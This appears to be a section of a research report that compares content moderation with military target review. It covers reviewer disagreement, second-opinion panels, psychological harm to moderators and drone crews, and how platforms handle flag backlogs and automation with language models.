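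A detailed policy doesn't settle the hardest cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two AI models given the same complete policy sometimes reached different decisions. Two of the paper's authors then judged which model was right, and the kappa for their agreement with each other was only 0.27. They judged only cases on which the models had disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary posts.

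Reviewers also differ in local knowledge. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Highlights Lack of Clarity Around Rules on Content* concerns a post that accused someone of blasphemy in Pakistan, where such an accusation can put a person in danger. Meta's internal guidance specifically covered this situation, yet several reviewers found no violation, and only the company's policy experts recognised one. The Board asked for clearer public rules and for training tailored to countries like Pakistan. Measuring agreement among these reviewers would not have revealed the problem, because they all made the same mistake.

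Tonneau's figures give mixed evidence on whether raters with local knowledge agree more. When raters judged whether English tweets were hateful, kappa was 0.42 for tweets from anywhere, but 0.64 for American tweets and 0.63 for Indian ones, each judged by a team assigned to that country. When raters judged whether hateful tweets were violent, kappa was 0.66 for English tweets from anywhere and 0.39 for the American sample. Each group had only two or three raters, so one unusual rater could account for much of either difference.

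Personal thresholds are harder to change. Two moderators can read the same insult, understand it equally well and still disagree about whether it is rude enough to remove. A rule can reduce this disagreement by replacing a judgement with something easier to observe. Meta, for instance, told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer a user's intent, partly because this "helps to reduce subjectivity". If the intent was unclear, its default was to remove the post. Such a default makes reviewers agree more often, but it may also lead them to remove legitimate news reports.

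Haste also causes disagreement. If two reviewers would agree on every item given enough time, but each independently makes mistakes on 5% of items when rushed, they will disagree on 9.5% of items. More detailed rules won't prevent these mistakes and could cause more, because hurried reviewers have little time to read the rules.

Often no one can tell afterwards which of these causes was responsible. Meta could not explain to the Board why two reviewers had wrongly removed the same news post, because it doesn't require moderators to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. An army that wants to know why its analysts disagree will need at least a short written reason for each decision, and writing those reasons also takes time.

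### Predicting disagreement with Venire

Having several people review every item would make decisions more consistent, but few moderation teams have the time. Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a system for Reddit, to find the items where extra reviewers are most useful.

Its model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to rule. When a new comment arrives, the model predicts each team member's verdict and recommends a panel if the predicted majority is below 70%. It can also recommend a panel after a moderator has decided, if it predicts that at least 80% of the team would disagree. Panel members can't see how their colleagues voted until they have voted themselves.

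Koshy and colleagues simulated such panels on two sets of comments. Each panel started with one reviewer's decision, added a second opinion and used a third person to break a tie. The researchers counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of everyone who had rated the comment.

| | Toxic comments | Rude comments on one Reddit forum |
|---|---|---|
| Size of dataset | 107,620 comments, five ratings each | 3,280 for training, 200 for testing |
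| Share sent to a panel to get nearly the full benefit | Just over 30% | About 60% |
| Accuracy in predicting whether raters would be closely divided | 73% | About 62%, the same as a human rater |

The second dataset is closer to a real review queue, because paid raters applied one of the forum's rules and the model was trained on only one past decision per comment. In a queue of 1,000 items, sending 60% to a panel means at least 600 extra reviews, plus tie-breaks. That is less work than sending every item to a panel, but still a large increase for a busy team.

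Sending a panel the items where the first reviewer had departed from the predicted majority worked better than sending it the most controversial items, because a second opinion was likely to correct an unusual decision. On the toxic comments, sending the most controversial items to a panel hardly improved consistency. If 60% of a large team would remove a post, one random member agrees with the majority 60% of the time, and a panel of three about 65% of the time. If 90% would remove it, a panel raises the figure from 90% to 97%.

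Six moderators then tried Venire on real comments. They generally said that its predictions affected whether they called a panel but not how they voted, although Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice their own bias. Another limitation for targeting is that Venire treats the majority view as the standard. That is defensible for deciding what counts as rude on a forum, but a lone analyst who says that a building is a school may be right when the rest of the team is wrong.

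### Which analyst opens the file

No published study appears to have tested how often working target analysts, or the military lawyers who advise them, agree about the same nominations. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the closest legal study, tested the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

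The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academic experts in law or moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. They read two military scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The experts did not converge on an answer. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did.

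A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argued that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. That may go too far, since two difficult scenarios can't show how often lawyers would agree on an ordinary day's targets. But in close cases, the choice of lawyer probably makes a difference. An army could get almost perfect agreement among its lawyers by setting a maximum number of expected civilian deaths for each type of target, but that maximum could still be far too high.

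Wildlife surveys are a civilian parallel for the review of military imagery. Converse, Lippitt and colleagues (2025) developed a method for measuring how reliably people label aerial photographs, because even skilled observers may interpret a complex scene differently. Military analysts presumably agree more often about a tank in an open field than about a vehicle under trees, and least often about whether a person belongs to an armed group.

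The moderation evidence therefore suggests that approval of a borderline nomination will depend partly on which analyst reviews it. Suppose two analysts both conclude that a man is 80% likely to be a militant. If one approves nominations at 70% and the other requires 90%, the first will approve this one and the second will reject it, even though they agree about the evidence. If analysts disagreed as often as the reviewers in the kappa example, who split on 100 items in 1,000, the outcome of one nomination in ten would depend on which analyst reviewed it.

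The Pakistani video suggests a further risk, which is that software can keep presenting the same evidence until it reaches a more lenient reviewer. Meta's software kept flagging the video, and a second reviewer found a violation after the first had cleared it. Suppose that targeting software nominates the same man five times, each time to a different analyst with an independent 30% chance of approving him. There is then an 83% chance that at least one analyst approves him, although most would reject him. A rejection protects him only if it prevents another nomination until there is new evidence.

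### When a second reviewer helps

An army can reduce this dependence on one analyst by requiring two approvals. As with the successive approvals by an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, the gain depends on whether the second reviewer judges each nomination separately. The table uses the earlier example of 900 correct and 100 wrong nominations. The first reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones, and the second reviews those the first approved.

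| Second reviewer | Correct nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one who copies the first | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| Mostly defers (catches 10%, wrongly rejects 1%) | 846 | 45 | 5.0% |
| Judges independently (catches 50%, wrongly rejects 5%) | 812 | 25 | 3.0% |

The independent reviewer halves the number of wrong approvals at the cost of 43 more correct targets.

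An army experiment gives some reason to doubt that the first verdict should be hidden from the second reviewer. Doten, Cockrell and Sadacca (1966), in *The Use of Teams in Image Interpretation*, tested soldiers who were about to graduate from the US Army's image interpretation course. Working in pairs, the soldiers searched aerial photographs for military targets and then checked each other's work. Some checkers saw everything their partner had marked and written, while others saw only part of it or just the number of targets.

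Checkers with full knowledge of the first answer produced more complete reports and worked more efficiently, with no difference in accuracy, so seeing that answer evidently didn't make their check worthless. But they also had the photographs, and their job included looking for targets their partner had missed. A second reviewer who sees only a one-paragraph summary and the word "approved" has much less to go on besides the first verdict.

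The rule for combining the two answers made more difference. When the team reported only targets that both men accepted, accuracy was high but they missed more real targets. When the checker alone decided, accuracy was lower but they missed fewer. When the two men discussed their disagreements and then reported only the targets they agreed on, they recovered many of the missed targets with a slight loss of accuracy, but took longer. For lethal decisions, requiring both reviewers to agree is safer, and discussion is probably worth the time when the target isn't about to move.

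The army also tested whether interpreters could tell which of their own answers needed checking, and found that they could only to a limited extent. Some of the Reddit moderators similarly worried that colleagues using Venire might not recognise when they needed a panel. An army therefore shouldn't rely entirely on analysts to request a second opinion. It could also get second opinions on a random sample of cases.

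Comparing answers can also improve the reviewers. Cockrell (1969), in *Maintaining Target Detection Proficiency Through Team Consensus Feedback*, had 60 newly trained interpreters practise for three days without being told the right answers, either alone or in teams that compared their work. Those in teams improved more than those who worked alone at avoiding invented targets, but not at finding targets they had been missing. This is encouraging for the review of nominations, where an invented target is a wrong flag. But comparison can't correct a mistake that everyone on the team makes, and reviewers who have all seen the same machine score are more likely to share its mistakes.

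A second reviewer is most useful when they have different evidence, such as a newer image or a source that the first didn't open. If both have the same file, the second can still correct the first's slip or unusually low threshold for approval, but not an out-of-date entry like the one for the Minab school. The second judgement is worthless if the reviewer would approve the nomination regardless of the evidence because a colleague or the machine already has.

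High agreement between first and second reviewers doesn't show whether the second reviewers are deferring to the first, because good judgement and copying can both produce it. An army could test for deference by adding a false note to half of the planted errors described earlier, saying that a colleague had approved them. If second reviewers reject 60% of the files without the note and 15% of those with it, most of their agreement on wrong nominations is deference.

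## Psychological harm to reviewers and its effect on their decisions

Research on people who review violent material deals mainly with four conditions. *Post-traumatic stress disorder* (PTSD) can follow exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Its symptoms are intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders, lasting changes in mood and beliefs, and constant alertness. Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma can be a cause, but exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of the person's job, as it is for moderators.

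*Secondary traumatic stress* has similar symptoms and comes from exposure to other people's suffering, as when a social worker listens to an abused child. *Burnout* is exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of achieving little. It comes from the strain of the job, so a clerk who never sees a violent image can burn out.

*Moral injury* is lasting guilt, shame or loss of meaning after events that violate a person's own moral beliefs. The military definition in *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on police, firefighters and paramedics, covers committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about such acts. According to *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (2026), people who followed the rules can still suffer moral injury, for instance after a military operation that killed civilians. *The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* (2026) explains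 that moral injury centres on wrongdoing, whereas PTSD centres on fear, though many people have both.

A reviewer can develop PTSD or secondary traumatic stress from what they see, and moral injury from their own actions. These causes overlap, because taking part in a killing can also lead to PTSD, and witnessing a wrong can also cause moral injury.

### How many moderators are ill

The most thorough measurements are in *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-funded study by psychologists at the University of Washington. They recruited 166 moderators by email through international contractors, targeting workers in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators were 28 years old on average and spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Two-thirds handled child abuse content. The full group reported an average of 13 intrusive memories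 from work in the previous two weeks.

A second sample, from the Seattle area, had 19 moderators and a comparison group of 26 data labellers and technical support workers, who did not expect to see distressing content. Everyone filled in standard questionnaires. The table gives the share who scored above the usual cut-off for each problem.

| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
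|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches or stomach trouble | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

The paper also gives a PTSD rate of 47.8% for the international sample, but this is 43 probable cases among only the 90 people who reported a traumatic event. The rate among all 166 people in the sample is 25.9%.

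In the US sample, moderators did not differ significantly from the comparison group in their questionnaire scores for PTSD or depression. Trained interviewers then assessed both groups and found current PTSD in one of the 19 moderators and in no one in the comparison group. The questionnaire had suggested PTSD in five of those moderators.

Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and again nobody in the comparison group did. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an eightfold risk, but that estimate is based on only three cases. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 people in the comparison group. But nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some of these episodes may have happened before they started.

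The interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe, averaging 5.6 out of 80 against 0.04 for the comparison group. Much of this gap seems to arise because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying traumatic exposure. Only one person in the comparison group had one, so the other 25 apparently counted as zero.

A screening questionnaire, like a classifier that flags posts, produces many wrong flags when the illness is uncommon. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 moderators have PTSD, and a questionnaire identifies 45 of them but also wrongly marks 20% of the other 950. It marks 235 people, or 23.5%, fewer than one in five of whom have PTSD. These error rates are assumptions, but they show how a result near 26% could arise from a true rate of 5%. The interviews can't establish the 5% figure either, because one case among 19 people is compatible with a true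 rate anywhere from almost zero to about 26%.

Another survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024), found that 53% of moderators scored above the clinical cut-off for general psychological distress. The researchers recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 people who started it, 167 finished.

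Samples like these can overstate or understate the harm. A survey about mental health may attract people who are struggling, while those who became too ill to work have already left. Some of those who remain play down their symptoms. For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 moderators from eight countries, all of whom had reviewed child sexual abuse material. Some said at first that the job hadn't affected them, but every one of them described current or past difficulties when the interviewers asked further.

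Moderators' difficulties included nightmares, panic attacks and images of abuse that came back during sex. Some avoided children. One told their grandparents only that they worked as a "researcher", and several felt unable to talk to friends or family about the job.

Cultural differences add to the uncertainty. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024) examined 143 studies that tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations, and found serious gaps in regions where companies commonly hire moderators. A cut-off that works well for American patients may identify too many or too few people in Manila.

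### Exposure and working conditions

In both of Gauthier's samples, how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing material did not predict PTSD or depression. Most spent four hours or less, so the hours varied little and an effect would have been hard to detect.

In Spence's survey, moderators who saw distressing material every day had more symptoms than those who saw it less than once a month. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysis controlled for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Supportive colleagues may protect moderators, or distressed moderators may withdraw from their colleagues and feel guiltier about breaks. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

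The strongest predictor in Gauthier's study was how often people had negative thoughts about themselves, such as "I'm a loser". Stress in daily life and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, were also associated with worse symptoms. In both samples, moderators who thought wellbeing was a low priority at their workplace were more depressed.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that their findings "strongly implicate organizational context". The data do not support so strong a conclusion. Workplace culture did not significantly predict PTSD in either sample, and it did not predict depression three months later. Depressed people may also judge their employers more harshly. Negative thoughts and avoidant coping did predict later symptoms of both conditions, but negative thoughts are close to being a symptom of depression.

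In the international sample, moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse PTSD and depression symptoms. If secrecy is part of the cause, target reviewers are probably worse off. A moderator under a non-disclosure agreement can usually say a little about the work, but an intelligence officer may not be allowed to say anything.

### Claims for compensation

In 2018 Selena Scola, a former Facebook moderator, sued the company and said that daily exposure to images of rape and murder had given her PTSD. Facebook settled in May 2020 for $52 million, with at least $1,000 for each current or former moderator covered. The settlement doesn't establish how many moderators were ill or why.

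Less than a month after Facebook's PTSD settlement, the contractor Accenture told many North American moderators to spend more time reviewing content, according to The Intercept's *Weeks After PTSD Settlement, Facebook Moderators Ordered to Spend More Time*. Teams that reviewed child abuse had to do so for 6.3 hours a day, up from 5.5. Facebook said it had not increased its guidance on hours for any contractor. Moderators told The Intercept that they had used the lost 48 minutes to recover before going home.

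Former moderators in Kenya have since brought claims against Meta over psychological harm, and in 2025 the campaign group Foxglove was preparing a case for moderators in Ghana. A medical examination can show that a claimant is ill, but claimants are even less representative of moderators as a whole than survey respondents are.

### Drone crews and imagery analysts

Drone crews are the best-studied military group whose work resembles target review. They watch people on live video, sometimes kill them, and then examine the result.

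*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used an anonymous questionnaire. US Air Force commanders emailed the link to their drone crews, and about half responded. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covered 715 crew members who had seen at least one traumatic event in real time. In *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (2022), Nelson, Wilson and Kurina instead looked for diagnoses in the records of 678,548 enlisted American soldiers. A smaller study, *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, sampled two squadrons to find out whether people who screen positive meet the full criteria for PTSD.

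| Group | Number | Method | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| International moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | 166 | Questionnaire | 25.9% |
| US moderators (Gauthier and colleagues) | 19 | Clinical interview | 5.3% (one person) |
| Air Force drone crews (Chappelle and colleagues) | 1,084 | Questionnaire | 4.3% |
| Air Force drone crews with a traumatic exposure (*Combat and operational risk factors*) | 715 | Questionnaire | 6.2% |
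| Army drone operators (Nelson and colleagues) | 2,856 | Diagnoses in records, 2012 to 2014 | 3.3% |
| Air Force drone crews (*Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*) | 85 | Full diagnostic criteria | No current cases due to remote warfare |

The table doesn't show that moderating is several times as traumatic as flying an armed drone, because the studies used different questionnaires and surveyed different kinds of people. Armed forces select their recruits, and a pilot may hesitate to admit symptoms even in an anonymous survey sent through a commander. Medical records probably miss more cases than surveys do. According to Chappelle and colleagues, fewer than 1% of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their records, although 4.3% reported enough symptoms in the survey to suggest one.

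Other enlisted soldiers in Nelson's data had a PTSD rate of 6.9%. The drone operators' risk of a diagnosis was still 34% lower after the researchers adjusted for age, recent combat and other differences. Operators were also 35% less likely to have been screened, so doctors may have missed some cases. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), 41 Israeli drone operators likewise had average depression and anxiety scores below the diagnostic cut-offs.

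Drone crews can be under heavy stress even when few of them have PTSD. In an Air Force survey covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress, which the researchers linked more to long, erratic schedules than to combat. Chappelle and colleagues similarly found that PTSD symptoms were more common in people who worked over 50 hours a week.

In the 2019 study, crew members were also more likely to meet the symptom criteria for PTSD the more often they had seen enemy forces kill civilians or had felt partly responsible for the death or injury of bystanders. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) describes a sensor operator called Simmo who watched a prisoner's beheading while "powerless to do anything about it". Another crew member, who had killed from conventional aircraft and from a Reaper, was surprised that his body reacted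 in the same way to both.

Imagery analysts would be an even closer match for target reviewers, but researchers have studied them less. *Fortifying Remote Warriors* (2019), an article in the US Air Force's professional journal, cites a study that found PTSD symptoms in 2 to 5% of airmen. One Air Force survey found that PTSD symptoms were about equally rare among intelligence operators (2.5%) and colleagues in the same units who did other jobs (2%), but the intelligence operators were more distressed.

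### A name, a score and a file

Some target reviewers see hardly any violence. In the officers' account of Lavender, the reviewer had a name, a rating and often a voice recording, and somebody else dropped the bomb. Such a reviewer probably has a low risk of PTSD from the material itself, because it consists of data such as phone records rather than traumatic images.

People can suffer moral injury without seeing images of the harm. An officer who approves a strike on a man and later learns that the man's children died with him has taken part in the act and learned its result. Nobody appears to have published a study of mental health among people who approve targets from a file alone, so how often this causes lasting harm is unknown.

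Most people who go through a morally troubling event don't develop a moral injury, at least by the usual measures. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025), 504 Swedish veterans described a morally challenging situation on deployment, and eight (1.6%) scored above the cut-off for moral injury. But many of the situations quoted in the paper involved being unable to help someone, such as a wounded civilian whom the veterans' own hospital refused to admit. Approving a strike that kills the wrong family could well do a reviewer more psychological harm.

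According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, drone crews can bond with people they have watched for months, and killing them can then cause emotional turmoil. A reviewer who spends 72 seconds on a file has no time to form such a bond. That may protect the reviewer's health, but it could also make it easier to approve the target.

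In Spence's survey, moderators who heard how their work helped users were less distressed. Honest feedback to people who review targets for an army would also include their mistakes and the bystanders killed. Withholding that feedback might spare some reviewers guilt, but they would have no way to learn which of their approvals were wrong.

### Whether harm changes decisions

There is good evidence that some moderators suffer psychological harm, but almost no evidence on whether it changes their decisions. None of these studies compared reviewers' symptoms with their error rates. However, researchers and moderators have described several changes in moderators that could plausibly affect their decisions.

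One effect of the work on reviewers is numbness. A moderator told Spence, Bifulco and colleagues that people "transform into robots" and suppress their emotions. Many seemed to learn this in their first few months, and it helped them do the job. A numb moderator might fail to notice that a video is unusually cruel, but might also apply the rules more consistently than a distressed colleague. In targeting, the worry is that reviewers will give the five-hundredth approval less thought than the fifth. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

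The limited evidence from drone pilots suggests that they don't generally become indifferent. Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo of the US Air Force interviewed pilots, and about 74% reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Playing Around*. He also found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but chose not to, because they thought the situation didn't call for it or would cause too much collateral damage (C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds*, 2015). These cases show that a person late in the process can still stop a strike. We can't say that emotion led these pilots to hold fire, because we don't know how many strikes the pilots carried out or whether those who held fire had stronger emotions.

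Avoidance could reduce the evidence a reviewer takes in. Someone who dreads a type of video may mute it, look away or decide early. In a target queue, an analyst who can't bear to watch footage of a strike's aftermath might miss signs that the nomination was wrong. One moderator in the interviews did the opposite, watching more than the job required out of a feeling of responsibility to keep an abused child company, even years after the event.

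Constant suspicion might lead a reviewer to approve nominations on weaker evidence. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues found that some female moderators of child abuse material became suspicious of men in general, but they recorded this in the moderators' private lives, not in their decisions at work. A target reviewer who began to see every adult man as a probable militant would reject fewer correct nominations but also catch fewer wrong ones.

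Tiredness and poor concentration have slightly better support. In Chappelle's survey, difficulty concentrating was among the five most frequently reported symptoms both for drone operators who met the PTSD criteria and for those who didn't. *Fortifying Remote Warriors* goes further, saying that burnout and distress prevent an analyst from giving a task undivided attention, but it does not measure missed targets or wrong identifications. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions could be a warning sign of stress. Platforms could check this against their records of handling time.

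Harm can also affect decisions by causing reviewers to quit. One moderator in the interviews said turnover was higher in teams that handled child abuse and terrorism than in those that handled bullying or election misinformation. Others said colleagues often left when they planned to have children. Respondents to Spence's survey had been moderators for more than four years on average, but people who stay longer are bound to be overrepresented in a survey of current staff.

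A simple calculation shows how turnover could affect the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. Suppose a new reviewer takes six months to learn the job, catching 30% of wrong flags during that time and 60% afterwards. If everyone leaves after one year, half the staff are learners at any time and the average catch rate is 45%. If everyone stays three years, one in six is a learner and the average is 55%. This difference depends entirely on the assumed gain from experience, which no published figure supports. Long service could instead lower the catch rate if reviewers come to trust the software too much.

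An army or a platform could test much of this conjecture by randomly assigning reviewers to several weeks of either strike footage or harmless vehicle images, giving both groups the same planted errors, and comparing how many each group catches. Independent researchers would have to survey the reviewers about their mental health and keep the answers from commanders, since few officers would admit to nightmares if they could lose their posts for it.

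### Responsibility for deaths

Moderators' experience suggests that some army reviewers who watch strikes and their aftermath will have intrusive memories and sleep poorly. It also suggests that questionnaires will indicate far more PTSD than clinicians confirm, and that support from colleagues may matter as much as the number of images reviewers see.

Evidence from content moderation can't show an army how people react to causing a death. The killing in a video took place before the moderator opened it, and Gonzalez and Matias define content review partly by the reviewer's inability to intervene in the situation on the screen. A moderator's mistake can do real harm by leaving the video up or deleting evidence of a war crime, but the moderator did not order the killing. Moderators can still suffer moral injury, for example from enforcing rules they think are wrong.

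Because target reviewers can intervene, drone crews are a better guide to their moral injury than content moderators are, although drone crews usually see the person they kill and a file reviewer may not. The power to reject a nomination might spare a reviewer some of the helplessness Simmo described, but it also makes the reviewer responsible for wrongful approvals and rejections. An officer who approved a strike on the wrong house may reject the next doubtful nomination, while one who rejected a nomination and then heard that the man had killed a fellow soldier may approve the next doubtful one.

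## What platforms do when flags outnumber reviewers

Software can produce thousands of extra flags at almost no cost, but each one takes a reviewer time to examine. An organisation with more flags than its reviewers can handle has five basic options: hire more people, spend less time on each flag, raise the software's threshold for flagging, rank the flags and leave the lowest ones unread, or let the software act alone.

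### What each choice does to mistakes

Suppose software produces 1,000 flags a day, 100 of them wrong, and the staff have time to examine 500 properly. As in earlier examples, reviewers catch half of the wrong flags and reject 5% of the correct ones. Suppose also that they catch only 30% of the wrong flags if they halve the time per flag, and that 20 of the 500 highest-scoring flags are wrong.

| Choice | Wrong flags acted on | Correct flags not acted on | Staff needed |
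|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough people to review everything | 50 | 45 | Double |
| Halve the time per flag | 70 | 45 | Same |
| Raise the threshold until 500 flags remain | 10 | 444 | Same |
| Rank by seriousness and review the top 500 | 25 | About 470 | Same |
| Let software act on every flag | 100 | 0 | Almost none |
| Let software act on the 500 highest scores, and review the rest | 60 | 21 | Same |

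Raising the threshold causes the fewest wrong removals but leaves nearly half the violations up. Ranking has a similar effect, but the organisation can choose which violations to miss. If it ranks flags by score alone and reviews only the top 500, the effect is the same as raising the threshold.

The mixture in the last row does almost as well as doubling the staff, without hiring anyone, which largely explains why platforms let software decide near-certain cases. But nobody looks at the 20 wrong flags with high scores, and a reviewer would have caught half of them.

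Software can also close a case without a human reviewer. Meta says that when its technology can analyse a post a user has reported, it automatically takes action "or not". Wrongly closing a report leaves a violation up but never removes a harmless post.

### What full human review would cost

Tonneau and colleagues estimated the cost of the first option, hiring reviewers, for hate speech on Twitter. In their sample from September 2022, an average of 0.29% of tweets across eight languages were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

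In a simulated queue, software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how many likes, replies and shares they get in their first ten minutes. Moderators work from the top of the list, each reviewing 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds. Three moderators independently review each tweet, a deliberately generous assumption since many platforms rely on one. Moderators earn $20 an hour for English and less for every other language, down to $4.53 for Arabic. The cost estimate excludes management, training and premises, and assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they see.

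The table compares the study's main assumptions with its cheapest alternative, in which one reviewer checks each tweet at a rate of 200 tweets an hour. The last row is a calculation that is not in the study, based on the same wages and the roughly 98 million original tweets a day that the study's figures imply.

| Goal, all eight languages | Three reviewers, 100 an hour | One reviewer, 200 an hour |
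|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets | 21,665 moderators, 7.9% of revenue | 3,611 moderators, 1.3% of revenue |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 26,654 moderators, 16.6% of revenue | 4,442 moderators, 2.8% of revenue |
| Review every tweet | About 367,000 moderators, 300% of revenue | About 61,000 moderators, 50% of revenue |

Having people read every tweet would have cost about three times Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. With ranking, moderators would have to read only about 6% of tweets to prevent 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets, because that engagement was so uneven. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got none in their first ten minutes, while the top 11% got 80% of it.

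Twitter's reported staffing was well short of this. In the simulation, that staffing prevented 24.5% of engagement with hate on average across six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. Their argument is persuasive for English, where preventing 80% of the engagement would cost 1.3% of revenue even with three reviewers per tweet. It is less persuasive for all eight languages together, where the cost would be 7.9% of revenue, a lot to spend on one type of violation.

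By the same figures, moderators would have to read about 7.1 million tweets a day, of which 180,000 are hateful, to reach 80% of the hateful tweets. If software removed all 7.1 million without review, it would take down about 38 other tweets for every hateful one.

### Automation during the pandemic

In March 2020, the pandemic closed moderation offices, and many reviewers could not do the job from home, partly because of privacy rules and the nature of the material. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all said they would rely more on software and warned users to expect more mistakes.

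YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little. Its published figures show that it removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. Over the same period, the number it restored on appeal rose from about 41,000 to 161,000, or from 0.7% to 1.4% of removals. These percentages are only a minimum for the error rate.

YouTube also reduced the harm from its mistakes by generally not issuing a strike (a formal penalty against a channel) when software had removed a video without human review. By September it was bringing more human reviewers back.

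At Facebook, the reviewer shortage mainly led to missed violations. The company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury, so it acted on less of this material when fewer reviewers were working. It also acted on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram.

### Meta's higher threshold

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove less content. It was removing millions of items a day, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta said it would require more confidence before its filters took content down. It would also stop searching for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. In many cases, more than one reviewer would have to agree before a post came down, and language models would give a second opinion on some decisions.

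If every removal needs two reviewers instead of one, the same staff can decide roughly half as many cases. A higher flagging threshold helps offset this because fewer posts reach the queue.

More violations probably stayed up as a result. In the first quarter of 2025, according to TechRound, bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic material rose to about 0.09%. Meta attributed part of the change to adjusting its filters to reduce wrong removals. The rise in bullying is about one extra view in 10,000, a small proportion but a large number of views on a platform of Facebook's size.

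### Language models replace moderators

When a platform changes its rules, people have to label new examples for an older classifier. A large language model can instead read the written rule along with the post. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes making a filter for requests to undress real people in about an hour. An operator can change what the filter catches by editing the policy. Willner had tested it on only one set of examples. Willner used to run trust and safety at OpenAI and co-founded a company that develops a model of this kind.

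Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors as AI moderation systems improved. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

TikTok has been cutting moderators too. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). This August it said it would close its Nashville office, cutting 250 jobs, including moderation staff (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). In Dublin it planned 320 new posts to offset its cuts, but still expected to lose about 300 workers overall (The Irish Times, 2026, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*).

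Some of the people who lost these jobs may have been replaced by other people rather than by software. TikTok did not attribute its July cuts to AI moderation and said it was centralising some of the work in fewer places, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Dan Israel's *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026) also describes platforms moving part of the work elsewhere while they turn to AI.

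TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That percentage is a share of removals, so it doesn't show how many of the detected videos broke the rules. Automated systems did not detect the other removed videos, which numbered up to 5.6 million.

### How well the models perform

In Meta's own tests since March, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations, The Decoder reports. Meta says that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, its newer systems caught twice as much as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta has not explained who decided the right answers in these tests.

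Tonneau and colleagues got a much worse result from GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. They gave it a short definition of hate speech and asked it to classify tweets from their sample. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged was not hateful. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and giving the model a longer policy might have helped, so this result probably understates what a platform can do now.

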